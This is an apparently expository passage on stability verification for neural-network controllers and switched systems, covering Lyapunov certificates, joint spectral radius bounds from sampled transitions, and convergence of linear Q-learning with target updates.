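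One way to check that a candidate Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a region is to divide the region into boxes and use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers (here 0 or 1), to bound the largest change in V over one step. Each 0/1 variable states whether a ReLU is active, so the solver searches through activation patterns. Units that cannot switch within a box need no variable, which prunes the search. Linear upper and lower bounds replace the plant's nonlinear terms. If the upper bound on the change is negative in every box, V decreases throughout the region.

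A decrease in V alone doesn't keep the state inside the region, so the guarantee covers only a level set of V that fits inside it. For the pendulum, the region included angles of up to 12 radians and speeds of up to 12 radians per second in either direction, an area of 576, and the certified level set had an average area of 132. Checking further rings around the region, without retraining, raised the average to 821. The whole process took about four minutes on a desktop computer. Of 60 runs with six kinds of Lyapunov function, 59 verified the initial region within the 15-minute limit.

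These results are encouraging, but the pendulum is an easy plant to control. Its motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity, so the pendulum never has to swing back and forth to get upright. For the vehicle, an ordinary quadratic function certified an average area of 56, more than twice as much as the best network, and took half the time.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the decrease in V is too small for the solver to confirm, so they prove that trajectories get close to the equilibrium but not that they converge to it. They also consider only one controller at a time. The same program could check whether V also decreases under a backup controller. If V decreases under both controllers throughout the region, the level set is safe to use with any monitor.

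Hu and colleagues try to close the gap near the equilibrium. They train policies with a single hidden layer of 50 or 80 tanh units, which are smooth and have no activation patterns. Their largest examples, the Lorenz system (a standard model of chaos) and a magnetically levitated iron ball, each have three state variables. The solver dReal checks the conditions outside a small ball around the equilibrium. It computes guaranteed bounds for V and its rate of change on a box, and if the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box and repeats the computation on the pieces.

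Inside the ball, a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearised closed loop can prove convergence. The proof holds up to some distance from the equilibrium, which depends on how quickly the system deviates from its linear approximation. If that distance covers the ball, trajectories converge all the way to the equilibrium. For the Lorenz system, the excluded ball has radius 0.1 and the local argument covers balls up to radius 0.83. For the magnet, the radii are 0.04 and 0.062, in rescaled coordinates.

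However, the bound on the curvature is only the largest value in a dense sample of points, so this last step isn't a proof. The true maximum would have to be more than eight times the sampled one to invalidate the result for the Lorenz system, but only about 1.54 times for the magnet. Guaranteed bounds on the second derivatives, computed in the same way as dReal's other bounds, would make this step a proof if they were tight enough.

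Unlike these two methods, *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* deals with switching. The pair of rotating modes in the previous section comes from that paper. Each mode has its own function, which must decrease while that mode acts. Whenever the monitor may switch from mode i to mode j, Vⱼ must be smaller than Vᵢ. The method can't cover arbitrary switching, because each function would then have to be smaller than the other in every state. If we allow equality, they have to be the same function.

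The experiments involve no learned policy, and some of them don't need a neural certificate. One has three linear modes,

(0.6 −0.1; 0.2 0.8), (0.6 0.1; 0 0.6) and (0.7 0.1; −0.3 0.7),

and a rule that says where each switch may happen. The Euclidean norm of every mode is below 0.83, so the system is stable under every switching signal, including all those that the rule forbids.

The region in the paper's theorem is also too large. The theorem states that trajectories converge from every state in a disc where the conditions hold, but a trajectory can leave the disc while its Lyapunov function decreases. In the example with two rotating modes, the disc has radius 6, and mode B₁ takes the state from (0, 6) to a distance of about 6.9 before it comes back. Similarly, a trajectory can enter the smaller excluded ball around the equilibrium and then leave it again. As with the other methods, the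 guarantee holds only for level sets that fit inside the disc.

### Sum-of-squares verification

Detailleur and colleagues start from a policy that is already trained and avoid both boxes and lists of patterns. Their method relies on an exact algebraic description of a ReLU. The output y for the input v is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y − v ≥ 0 and y(y − v) = 0.

If the plant is polynomial, one such group of conditions for each unit, together with the plant's equations, describes the closed loop. The Lyapunov function can be a polynomial in the state and the units' outputs, so it can have a different formula for each activation pattern. Semidefinite programming can then be used to search for a function whose decrease can be proved from these conditions using sums of squares.

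Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification…* that an exact description is better than an approximate one because an approximate one allows several commands in the same state, and the certificate has to work for all of them. The averages in the pattern test have the same drawback. A tanh unit satisfies no polynomial equation, but a designer can replace it in the network with the function cv/√(1 + c²v²), which has a similar shape and does satisfy one.

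An unstable system can pass a local check that only requires a function to be nonnegative and to decrease near the equilibrium. For the unstable system x(t+1) = 2x(t), the function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it decreases at every step that starts within ½ of the origin. In that region V is largest at the equilibrium, so it decreases because the state is moving away. The 2025 papers therefore either restrict the search to functions with their minimum at the equilibrium, or require a proof that no trajectory leaves the region.

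The main test is a ReLU network that imitates a model predictive controller for a plant with two state variables. The network has two layers of five units, plus two units for saturation. These twelve units have 4,096 conceivable activation patterns, of which at most 768 can occur in the plane, but each semidefinite program covers all the patterns at once. The certified region extends about 0.9 from the origin along each axis. It includes some states in which the original predictive controller would have had no feasible command, but from which the plant still converges under the network.

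The solver works to a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶, so the published certificates are only approximate. The matrix that should be positive semidefinite has a zero in its top left corner and entries of up to about 10⁻⁵ next to it. If a positive-semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the rest of that row must also be zero, so this matrix is not exactly positive semidefinite. Turning the result into a proof would require rounding and an exact check of the kind described earlier.

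| Source | Plant | State variables | Policy | Certified region | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | inverted pendulum | 2 | ReLU, 177 parameters | average area 821 | 259 s |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | vehicle on a circle | 2 | ReLU, 177 parameters | average area 24 | 156 s |
| Hu and colleagues | Lorenz system | 3 | 80 tanh units | level set within 1 of the origin in each coordinate | not given |
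| Hu and colleagues | magnetic levitation | 3 | 80 tanh units | level set within 1.5 mm of the target height | not given |
| Hu and colleagues | inverted pendulum | 2 | 50 tanh units | level set within 3.14 rad and 2 rad/s | not given |
| *Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* | two rotating modes | 2 | none | level sets inside a disc of radius 6 | not given |
| Detailleur and colleagues | linear plant with saturation | 2 | 12 ReLUs | about 0.9 from the origin along each axis | not given |

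None of these plants has more than three state variables. Hu and colleagues name the amount of computation needed in high dimensions as a problem for future work, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli plan to extend their method to more dimensions.

### A joint spectral radius for nonlinear maps

A joint spectral radius can also be defined directly for nonlinear closed loops, without replacing them by matrices. In *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius*, Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco (2025) replace products of matrices by compositions of maps. The size of a map is the largest norm it produces from states of norm at most 1. As in the linear case, the radius is the long-run growth rate of the largest size as the compositions get longer.

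The maps must send a cone, such as the set of states with no negative coordinate, into itself. They must also be subhomogeneous, meaning that multiplying the state by λ ≥ 1 multiplies the result by at most λ. Under these assumptions, a bounded family of maps is asymptotically stable exactly when its radius is below 1. Much of the remaining theory also requires that a larger state never gives a smaller result. Neural networks with common activation functions and no negative weights or biases satisfy these conditions.

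With a composite controller, the whole closed loop must satisfy the conditions. Most feedback violates them because it counteracts deviations in both directions. The conditions are more natural for plants whose state consists of amounts that cannot be negative, such as the liquid in a set of tanks.

Changing the function h in the earlier example shows the difference from the pattern test. Suppose h has slope 1 up to x₂ = 1 and slope ½ beyond, and consider only states with nonnegative coordinates. At s = 0.8 the pattern matrices still have ρ = 1.131. Near the origin, a monitor that alternates between the policy and the backup makes the state grow at that rate. But the growth slows as the policy's slope falls, and the state approaches a cycle between (10, 0) and (8, 8).

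Deidda and colleagues bound the nonlinear radius by the radii of two simpler families, which describe the maps very close to zero and very far from zero. Here, those two radii are 1.131 and 0.980. The nonlinear radius is exactly 1, because no trajectory grows without limit and some never converge to zero.

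## Bounds when the dynamics are sampled or the policy is still learning

Every test so far assumes known matrices and a fixed policy. If the machine is a black box and an engineer can observe only how it moves from one state to the next, these observations can replace the matrices, but the bound on ρ then holds only with a stated confidence. If the policy is still training while it is in use, the learning rule is itself a switched system with its own joint spectral radius.

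### A norm fitted to observed transitions

Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2025), in *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme…*, consider a system with unknown modes. The experimenter places it in a state x with a random direction, lets it take one step and records the next state y. A random draw selects the mode, which the experimenter does not see. After N transitions, a solver finds the quadratic norm that minimizes the largest ratio ‖y‖/‖x‖ in the sample. This minimum is denoted r̂.

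It isn't yet a bound on ρ, because some mode may stretch an unsampled direction by more than r̂. To see how large the correction has to be, suppose we choose the norm before collecting any data. Rank all possible transitions by how much they stretch the state, and consider the top fraction ε. If the sample contains even one of these, at most a fraction ε of all transitions stretch the state by more than r̂. The chance that N independent samples all miss the top fraction is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to β, say 5 per cent, gives the ε that we can claim with confidence 1 − β. A norm fitted to the data needs a larger ε, because the fit adapts to the sample. With d adjustable entries, the condition becomes

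Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

If every mode acts with probability at least p, the directions that any one mode stretches by more than r̂ make up at most ε/p of the unit sphere. Linearity limits the damage they can do. A mode that sends a set of unit vectors into the ball of radius r̂ also sends all their weighted averages there. In the worst case the missing directions form two opposite caps. If the caps extend to an angle θ from their centres, the weighted averages of the remaining vectors still fill a ball of radius cos θ, so every mode has norm at most r̂/cos θ, and

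ρ ≤ r̂ / cos θ.

In the plane, with the Euclidean norm, θ = πε/(2p). For the running pair at s = 0.7, r̂ cannot exceed 0.98995, so the bound is below 1 once θ is below 8.1 degrees. If a fair coin selects the modes, getting θ that small takes 65 transitions at 95 per cent confidence and 299 at 99.9999 per cent. The number of transitions grows slowly with the required confidence because (1 − ε)ᴺ shrinks exponentially with N.

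Extra dimensions are expensive, because a cap of a given angle covers a rapidly shrinking share of the sphere. Suppose two equally likely modes both have Euclidean norm 0.9, so that the bound can tolerate caps of 25.8 degrees. The formula then gives these sample sizes at 95 per cent confidence:

| State variables | Share of directions in the two caps | Transitions, norm chosen in advance | Transitions, quadratic norm fitted |
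|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.7% | 20 | 42 |
| 3 | 10% | 59 | 208 |
| 5 | 1.45% | 412 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.016% | about 37,500 | about 850,000 |

The last column assumes that the fitted norm is nearly Euclidean. If its unit ball is a long, thin ellipsoid, a small patch of unsampled directions can become a large one in the coordinates that make the ellipsoid round. The patch can grow by a factor of up to

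κ = √(det P / λ_min(P)ⁿ),

where P is the matrix of the norm, λ_min(P) is its smallest eigenvalue and n is the number of state variables. For P with diagonal entries 1 and 100, κ is 10. The caps then have to cover a fraction κε/p of the sphere, and the bound is infinite once this fraction reaches 1.

### Choosing where to sample

Sampling in better coordinates remedies this. The experimenter draws x as before, places the system in Bx for some invertible matrix B, and applies B⁻¹ to the next state. With a suitable B, the fitted norm is nearly round and κ is close to 1. But the best B depends on the unknown modes, so in earlier work the same three researchers used one batch of data to guess B and a second to compute the bound.

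In their 2025 paper, they try two ways to improve the guess. The first is stochastic gradient descent on the expected logarithm of κ, with a new batch of transitions at each step. The second is a heuristic that adds one transition at a time, refits the norm to all the data so far, and moves B towards the matrix that would make this norm round. Both compute the final bound from fresh samples, so a poor choice of B loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

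Vuille and colleagues tested the methods on a consensus problem, in which agents try to reach agreement while their communication network switches between three unknown layouts. The agents succeed exactly when a switched system with five state variables is stable. Certifying stability at 95 per cent confidence took 5,400 transitions without adaptation, 2,200 with gradient descent, 1,600 with the older two-batch method and 600 with the heuristic. The methods ranked in the same order on a random system with three state variables and three modes. Gradient descent has the clearest theoretical motivation, but it needed more transitions than the two-batch method, and Vuille and colleagues have not proved that it converges.

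### Confidence in the sampling and proof about the system

The 95 per cent means that if many experimenters repeated the sampling procedure on the same system, at most 5 per cent of them would get a bound below the true ρ. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being stable. The running pair at s = 0.72 is unstable, with ρ of about 1.018, but it would pass the 65-transition test about once in 40,000 experiments, when every sample misses the directions that the modes stretch most. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. By contrast, anyone who has the matrices can check a certificate for them with certainty.

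The guarantee covers every switching signal, even though the modes are drawn at random during the experiment. But it depends on p, which the experimenter has to know beforehand. If a fault triggers an additional mode once in a thousand steps, 600 transitions have a 55 per cent chance of missing it. The experimenter must also fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps adding data until the bound drops below 1 has several chances to be wrong, and must divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among them.

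The theorem also assumes exact measurements. Under that assumption, an experimenter who can return the system to exactly the same state can use a method that needs fewer transitions. For five state variables and three equally likely modes, the experimenter picks five random states and their sum, and runs the system for one step from each of these six states 15 times. With a probability above 95 per cent, these 90 transitions show what all three modes do to each state. The image of the sum equals the sum of the other five images only when all six come from the same mode, so we can sort the images by mode and recover the exact matrices. All the certificates for known matrices can then be used. Measurement noise would invalidate both this method and the sampling bound as they stand.

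In 2024, Debauche, Edwards and colleagues replaced the quadratic norm with a small ReLU network V in *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*. They trained V on 500 random directions x to minimise the largest ratio V(Aᵢx)/V(x). They sampled only the directions, since computing this ratio for every mode requires each Aᵢx. They gave no confidence level.

| Method | 2 state variables, 2 modes (ρ = 8.6881) | 8 state variables, 8 modes (ρ = 1) |
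|---|---|---|
| One quadratic | 9.5868 | 2.4286 |
| Sum of squares, degree 4 | 8.7203 | 1.0006 |
| Network with 10 neurons | 8.6969 on average | below 1 in about half of the runs |

The network's numbers are not upper bounds, because V may grow faster between the samples. With only 100 samples, a network with two layers of ten neurons gave 8.5788 for the smaller system. This is too low to be an upper bound, since repeating the first mode twice and the second once already produces growth of 8.6881 per step. Debauche and colleagues turn the network into a valid norm by using the sampled points, rescaled so that V = 1, as the corners of a polytope. This raises the bound to 9.4157, which is slightly better than the bound from a single quadratic but much worse than the sum-of-squares bound, which took 1.5 seconds to compute.

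### Q-learning as a switched system

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a when the environment is in state s, measured by the rewards that follow. Later rewards count less, by a discount factor γ per step. With linear function approximation, the estimate is φ(s, a)ᵀθ, where φ(s, a) is a fixed list of features and θ is the list of parameters to learn. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the rule changes θ to

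θ + α φ(s, a) (r + γ max_u φ(s′, u)ᵀθ − φ(s, a)ᵀθ),

where α is the step size and the maximum is over all actions u.

Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, begin with the average of this update over all transitions. In each environment state s′, the maximum selects a greedy action π(s′). While the greedy actions stay the same, the update multiplies θ by the matrix

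A_π = I − α E[φ(s, a) (φ(s, a) − γ φ(s′, π(s′)))ᵀ]

and adds a constant vector. When θ changes enough to make a different action greedy somewhere, another matrix takes over. This is a switched affine system whose state is θ and whose modes are the possible policies. Two actions and three environment states give 2³ = 8 modes.

The constant cancels when we compare θ with a fixed point θ* of the update. In each environment state, the highest action value under θ minus the highest under θ* lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers φ(s′, u)ᵀ(θ − θ*). This difference is therefore a weighted average of those numbers, so each update multiplies the error θ − θ* by a weighted average of the matrices A_π. As with the ReLU policies in the previous section, averaging does not raise ρ. If ρ is below 1, there is a norm in which every update shrinks the distance between any two parameter vectors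 by a fixed factor. The update then has exactly one fixed point, and learning converges to it exponentially from any start.

In one example the environment has a single state, two actions with features 1 and −2, and no rewards, so the correct parameter θ is 0. The data contain the first action 90 per cent of the time, and α = 0.9. At γ = ½ the modes are the numbers 0.145 and −0.8, so ρ = 0.8. Starting from −2, θ moves to 1.6, 0.232 and 0.034. At γ = 0.9 the modes are 0.397 and −1.304, so ρ = 1.304 and the test fails. Learning still converges, because the second mode acts only when θ is negative and makes it positive, after which only the first mode acts.

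Lee and Lim's largest example has three parameters and eight modes. All eight modes have Euclidean norms below 0.97, which is enough to prove convergence. In the other examples, θ is a single number and ρ is the largest absolute value of a mode. So none of their examples shows a case where the joint spectral radius proves convergence but the Euclidean norm does not.

Real updates use single transitions instead of averages, which adds zero-mean noise. Lee and Lim assume that the transitions are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that ρ is below 1 for some step size α. Then ρ is also below 1 for every smaller step size, because reducing α replaces each mode with a weighted average of itself and the identity matrix. For small enough α, the expected error falls exponentially until it reaches a level at most proportional to √α. Dividing α by four halves this bound but makes learning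 about four times slower.

### Target updates

Deep Q-learning usually computes the maximum from an older copy of the parameters, called the target, and refreshes the copy after every m updates. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, analyses the effect for linear features. While the copy stays fixed, the updates approach a least-squares fit to fixed values. Solving that fit completely each time gives a different algorithm, projected value iteration, which has the same fixed points but different modes B_π. After m averaged updates with a fixed copy, the mode is

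B_π + Gᵐ(I − B_π), where G = I − α E[φφᵀ].

At m = 1 this is A_π. If α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ], then Gᵐ tends to zero as m grows. So if the modes B_π have a joint spectral radius below 1, learning converges to the exact fixed point for every sufficiently long period, even where plain Q-learning diverges.

The theorem doesn't say how long is sufficient, and intermediate periods can fail. Lee omits numerical examples with linear features, but the formula makes them easy to construct. Consider two environments with a single action, so that nothing switches and each mode is one number:

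- Environment 1 comes from Lee and Lim. It has two states with features 1 and −10 and always moves to the second. The data contain the first state 99 per cent of the time, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.
- Environment 2 alternates between two states with features 2 and −2, with γ = ½ and α = 0.45.

| Updates per target copy | Error factor per period, environment 1 | Error factor per period, environment 2 |
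|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.700 |
| 2 | −0.801 | 0.460 |
| 3 | −1.443 | −1.268 |
| 4 | −1.957 | 0.114 |
| 5 | −2.368 | −0.992 |
| limit | −4.025 | −0.500 |

In environment 1, plain Q-learning finds the answer in one step, but a period of three or more makes it diverge. In environment 2, plain Q-learning diverges. Q-learning also diverges there with a period of three, but it converges with a period of two or any period of four or more.

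*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) replaces the single period with an average over all periods, in which period m has weight (1 − λ)λ^(m−1). For small λ, the method is stable if plain Q-learning is, and for λ close to 1, it is stable if projected value iteration is. In environment 2, averaging removes the dependence on whether the period is odd or even, and learning converges exactly when λ is above 0.4375.

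Other algorithms move the target a small fraction β of the way towards the current parameters at every step. If the modes B_π have a joint spectral radius below 1 and α is in the same range as before, learning reaches the fixed point for every sufficiently small positive β. At β = 0 the target never moves, so learning cannot reach the fixed point.

Gaining stability can slow convergence. Lee shows that when each state-action pair has its own parameter and all parameters update together, ρ is γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ per period, where m is the number of updates in a period. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, ρ falls from 0.95 to 0.9001 as m goes from 1 to 10. But the longer period contains ten updates, so the rate per update worsens from 0.95 to 0.9895.

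### A learner that converges and a plant that does not

The matrices A_π act on the learner's parameters, while a different set of matrices, with its own joint spectral radius, acts on the state of the machine. One radius being below 1 implies nothing about the other.

A learner can converge to a policy that is optimal for its objective but makes the plant diverge. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with a cost of x² + 10u² per step, and each step's cost has half the weight of the previous one. The input that minimises the total weighted cost is about u = −0.144x, so the state grows by 5.6 per cent per step. This happens because the objective penalises control heavily and gives little weight to future costs.

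The opposite happens in another example by Lee and Lim, which has one state, one action, one feature equal to 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Each update multiplies the parameter error by −4.

Even if learning converges to a stabilising policy, the plant may diverge for a while first. Each change in the greedy actions can give the plant a new mode, and switching between stable modes can make the state grow, as it does for the running pair at s = 0.8. The monitor described earlier, which passes on a command only if the predicted state is small enough, protects the plant throughout training. But it also changes the distribution of transitions the learner trains on, and that distribution shifts as the policy changes. The convergence theorem for sampled updates assumes a fixed distribution, so it no longer applies.
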